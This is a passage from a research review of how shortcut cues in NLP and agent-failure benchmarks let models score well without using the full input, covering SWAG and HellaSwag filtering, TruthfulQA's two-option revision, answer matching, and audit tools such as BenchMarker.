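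How a model was trained affects whether it uses a cue. Xu and Gao tested this on 311 logs of an agent playing a text game, where the task is to find the one error planted in each log. Because of how the benchmark's makers planted the errors, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning is correct in 310 of the 311 logs.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, prompted without training on the benchmark, scored only 56–59%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models on the benchmark, training each twice. These scored 99.7–100% on the original logs, but with the added text the smaller of the two lost 98–99 points and the larger lost 31–36. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had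 lost fewer than 5 points with the same text.

An almost perfect cue therefore made little difference to the prompted models, while the fine-tuned ones learned to depend on it. RoBERTa was also fine-tuned, yet it still used the premise in most of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items. One likely reason is that the hypothesis alone gives the right label in only 70% of SNLI items, so a model that relies on it keeps making mistakes that training can correct. A model that relies on a cue that is right 99.7% of the time makes almost no such mistakes.

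## Benchmarks rebuilt to defeat these baselines

Models trained on data with reliable cues tend to learn them, so benchmark makers have tried to remove them. Their changes usually lowered the score of the baseline they targeted, but a stronger model or a different kind of baseline often still scored well.

### Changing the names, the items or the question writer

Hermann and colleagues replaced the names in CNN/Daily Mail with codes, which should stop a model from using outside information about people in the news. But the question-only gated reader had almost the same normalised gap on CNN as on Who-did-What, which keeps the names, so the codes gave CNN no clear advantage by this measure.

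The codes also do not prevent word matching. In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, a survey of remedies, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) point out that 73 of the 75 answerable CNN items in Chen, Bolton and Manning's sample can be solved from what they call superficial clues. "Superficial" is a little harsh, since 41 of the 73 require recognising a paraphrase.

Onishi and colleagues filtered Who-did-What, which lowered the scores of the simple rules they targeted, but a passage-only network trained later still did much better than chance.

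Another remedy is to have people write the questions from a different text than the one the system reads. DuoRC's question writers saw one version of a story, and the system has to answer from another version with different wording. This seems to make word matching harder. When Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word with a code, BERT kept 67% of its F1 on SQuAD but only 32% on DuoRC, though differences in passage length may account for part of the gap.

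The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 should stop a model from assuming that the answer is in the passage. Given only the sentences most similar to the question, BERT kept 75% of its F1 on the original SQuAD and 89% on SQuAD 2.0. But a model can earn some F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by always replying "no answer". BERT kept 71% of its F1 above that baseline, so the new questions hardly increased the need for the rest of the passage.

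### SWAG and adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, automated the removal of cues. SWAG has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The correct endings come from real video captions. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each item, and a procedure called adversarial filtering chose among them:

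1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and swap up to two per item for others that it rates more highly.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four small models meant to detect style. Three of them took only the second sentence as input, so adversarial filtering in effect uses a partial-input baseline to build the test. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then removed wrong endings that seemed as good as the real one.

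People scored 88% on SWAG. The best model scored 59% at first, but BERT soon passed 86%. Three teams then trained BERT without the first part of each item: Trichelair, Emami and colleagues in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018); Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues in *HellaSwag* (2019); and Sugawara and colleagues.

| Study | Full item | Without the context | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
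| Trichelair and colleagues | 80.9% | 70.0% | 0.81 |
| Zellers and colleagues (2019) | 86.7% | 74.8% | 0.81 |
| Sugawara and colleagues | 85.4% | 74.9% | 0.83 |

The full scores differ by almost six points, but the normalised gaps are nearly the same. When Zellers and colleagues also shuffled the words of each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the unaltered input.

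To find out why the filter had missed so much, they ran it again with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from OpenAI's GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, so it can't remove a recognisable style that all of them share.

Sugawara and colleagues suspected another cause, that BERT was helped to recognise the machine-written endings by having trained on BookCorpus, a large collection of books also used to train SWAG's language model. But GPT had trained on BookCorpus too, and BERT could barely recognise GPT's endings after filtering. Shared training text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

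### HellaSwag

For HellaSwag, SWAG's successor, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. They also added how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions.

On the short captions, filtering cut BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the remaining wrong endings were realistic. Crowdworkers replaced these endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94% and BERT's to about 52%. Some of the difficulty that adversarial filtering creates can therefore come from answers that are labeled wrong but are also reasonable.

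On HellaSwag, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. The best pre-BERT model on SWAG fell from 59% there to 33.3% on HellaSwag, so the filter also worked against a model that was not used to build it. It did not work against later models, since T5-Large reached 72.1% and Qwen3-4B 87% when given only the endings. Ovcharov's exam questions for judges were also screened with one model, which did not protect them against stronger ones.

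Zellers and colleagues expected this. They argue that benchmarks have to be rebuilt as models improve, and that a task is solved only when nobody can build a harder version.

### Cleaning HellaSwag by hand and by machine

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. It found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong options of 68.6% of items, but in only 24.1% of the correct options. It also judged that 85.1% of items had an implausible wrong option. One such option is a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

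On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same when the question text was removed. The researchers conclude that the text was not decisive in these cases. But as with other partial-input results, this does not show that the models ignored the text when they had it. OLMo 2 32B scored about 87% with the text and 65% without it, so it evidently used the text for some items.

The same group released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag with about 1,530 items, or 15% of the validation set (PleIAs, *GoldenSwag*, 2025). Models prompted without the question do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. But the choices-only classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag, six points higher than on HellaSwag.

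Both results make sense if the cleaning removed glaring errors, which a prompted model can detect, and left subtler differences between human and machine writing, which a model has to learn from examples. It also removed most items with several acceptable endings. Those items probably contained the machine-written endings hardest to tell from human ones, so removing them would make the classifier's task easier.

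Correcting a benchmark's language did not help much with PIQA either. PIQA asks which of two procedures would achieve a physical goal, and Global PIQA is a manually corrected version in many languages. Without the question, Gemma 3 12B picked the right procedure for 77.1% of the PIQA items and 79.7% of the English Global PIQA items. The difference is noise, since the second set has only 100 items, but both scores are far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model may get some items right because one procedure is more sensible than the other, whatever the goal.

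Gemma scored 49.8% on Winogrande without the question. The options are single words, which give a model little to judge. But Gemma scored only 58.9% with the question, so the test was also hard for it.

### Making both steps necessary

One paragraph is often enough to answer a multi-hop question, because the text has only one candidate of the right type or because part of the question already identifies the answer. For example, if a question asks for a person who founded a certain company and was born in a certain town, the company is usually enough to identify the person. Gardner and colleagues suggest that dataset makers should count the candidates of each type in the text and check the question for relations like "founder" or "father".

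In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced the term "disconnected reasoning" for the general problem of a model using the supporting facts separately and never combining them. They estimated that XLNet, a pretrained language model, earned only 18 of its 72 F1 points on HotpotQA by combining facts.

Trivedi and colleagues built the MuSiQue benchmark (2022) by combining single-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. They joined two questions only if the second depended on the answer to the first, and filtered out combinations that a model could answer without connecting the steps. A model limited to one paragraph at a time scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier multi-hop benchmarks. Whereas HellaSwag was cleaned by searching finished questions for faults, Trivedi and colleagues controlled how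 each question was put together.

### TruthfulQA with two options

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice version originally offered one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. A model could therefore do well by avoiding options that resembled one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question.

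The benchmark's makers responded with a version that has only two options per question. They picked each wrong answer by hand and tried to match it to the correct one in length and format. In *New Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), they argue that models had probably not exploited the old flaw much, because nearly all models score higher with two options than with the longer list.

But two options also make guessing easier. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 85% with two options and 76% with five. It would do better with five only if the old flaw added more than nine points to its score, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller benefit.

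Chandak and colleagues' choices-only classifier scored 83% on the two-option version, which means it solved about 66% of the items after correcting for lucky guesses. The decision tree scored 79.6% on the original five-option version, or about 75% after the same correction. If the two classifiers are comparable at all, the repair removed only a small part of the problem.

*Judging by the Cover* (September 2026) identifies some of the remaining cues. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that uses six features of this kind, including length and hedging, picks the true answer in 68.9% of the pairs. The researchers then removed pairs one by one, retraining the classifier after each removal, until it did little better than chance. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2%.

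That score is low because the same classifier decided which pairs to remove. The models used to filter SWAG also scored low on it. A better test used 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the features typical of a true one. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, scored 61.8% on these pairs after training on the original data and 73.3% after training on the cleaned data. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, so it no longer clearly relied on the reversed cues, but it still did no better than guessing. Five of the nine kinds of classifier improved significantly.

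Checking PIQA for the same six features reveals almost nothing, although Gemma could answer over three quarters of its items without the question. An audit for a fixed list of cues can therefore miss most of what a language model can use.

### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and grading by answer matching. The model being tested receives only the question and writes a response. A second model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and checks whether the response means the same as the reference. This is usually easier than judging a response without a reference, because the second model does not have to answer the question itself.

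The first test of the method used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers software can reliably check. The table shows how well several grading methods agreed with the software, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
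| DeepSeek v3 judging replies without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In most of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model got the problem right with options and wrong without them. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which are a drawback of the format even when the options contain no cues.

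The researchers had people grade the replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent language models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

Answer matching also changed the rankings of models. Smaller commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open-weight models, including a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, moved down. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%. A model that solves 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 70% on a four-option test, so removing the chance to guess explains a good part of that fall.

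The cost was no higher than for multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options. But more than half of the questions were unusable without their options. For example, "Which of the following is true?" has no single answer without them. Most of the remaining questions were in science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving several answers or a vague one.

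### Answers known without the passage

Removing the options does not help if a model has already learned the answer. GPT-4o, for example, could answer some of Li and colleagues' news questions without the article or the options.

A newly written passage cannot have been in a model's training data, but the data may still cover its subject, so Sugawara and colleagues proposed using fictional texts.

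Inventing the passage does not remove cues from the answer options, though. Mina is a made-up girl in RACE++, but a reader without the passage can still rule out David as her sister's name. Invented passages therefore work best with free-text answers. A question-only baseline is worth running even then, because a question like "Was the old bridge safe?" may suggest its own answer.

### Borrowing the rules of exam writers

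Exam writers have long had rules for multiple-choice questions. *BenchMarker* turns some of these rules into automatic checks run by language models. It searches the web for each item, looks for shortcuts in the options, and applies 19 writing rules, such as making wrong options plausible and having only one correct answer.

*BenchMarker* checked 12 benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. All the HellaSwag items it checked broke two or more question-writing rules, which makes a question unacceptable by the standards used in education. Questions from real exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or machines, but more of them were available online, often on test-preparation sites.

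The shortcut check gives much lower figures than a plain choices-only test. On TruthfulQA, a majority vote of three language models picked the correct answer from the options alone for 83% of the items. *BenchMarker* counted only 6% as shortcuts, because in the other cases the models had also roughly inferred the question. The 6% figure could be too low, since a model can infer that the options are about a certain superstition and still choose the true one because it opens with "No".

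The tool also reveals side effects of earlier repairs.

| Change | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Several correct options | 18% | 4% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Grammar of question and options does not match | 68% | 79% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Implausible wrong options | 7% | 17% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Several correct options | 10% | 22% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the correct answer is "zero". GPT-4 Turbo added "does not change" as a wrong option. Models score lower on such items only because the benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong.

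Removing the items flagged as shortcuts left the ranking of ten language models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did. The makers conclude that writing errors are the more urgent problem. That may be right for rankings, but shortcuts could raise every model's score without changing the order.

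The checks are also imperfect. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, the best judge models scored 0.61 against human labels for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors. Language models also could not reliably repair faulty items. When three of them rewrote faulty TruthfulQA questions, about two thirds of the results still broke two or more rules, and more than half had a new error.

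### Who reports these scores

Kaushik and Lipton asked dataset makers in 2018 to publish question-only and passage-only scores, but such reporting remains uneven. Li and colleagues published scores without the article when they released OKBench in 2025, and *LongBench v2* included scores without the documents. Several reports on 2026 models, though, give *LongBench v2* scores only with the documents. *BenchMarker* surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

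Researchers have begun to apply the same check to benchmarks in which a model has to find the faulty step in an AI agent's failed run. Finding it should require comparing steps, such as noticing that the agent "placed" a book it had never found.

Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. It found the faulty step in all 311 text-game logs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 58.8% of them. In 3,276 runs of another agent system, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time from the agent's reasoning alone. The benchmark's makers had planted these errors by adding an instruction at one step, and the resulting text was evidently easy to recognise.

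The scoring rule can hide the same kind of weakness. In the Aegis benchmark, a model must identify which agents in a group caused a failure. Always blaming all of them scored 49.2% on a version of F1 that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets of agents, the score for blaming everyone fell to 1.5% and GPT-4.1's fell to 20.7%.

Position alone can also reveal the answer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right for 67–96% of the failures they studied. In most of these cases, the agent gave up and no single step had made success impossible, so by convention the label marked the point where the agent stopped, usually near the end.

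They then replayed the runs to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures had one, and the last-step rule scored near chance on those. The rule's high score therefore came from how people had defined the labels.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that uses position alone. The methods they tested did no better than that rule on the runs where the agent gave up, while several published systems clearly beat it on other data. These margins are hard to compare between benchmarks, because a perfect method can beat the rule by 33 points where the rule scores 67% but by only four where it scores 96%. Dividing each margin by the largest one possible on that benchmark would put them on the same scale.
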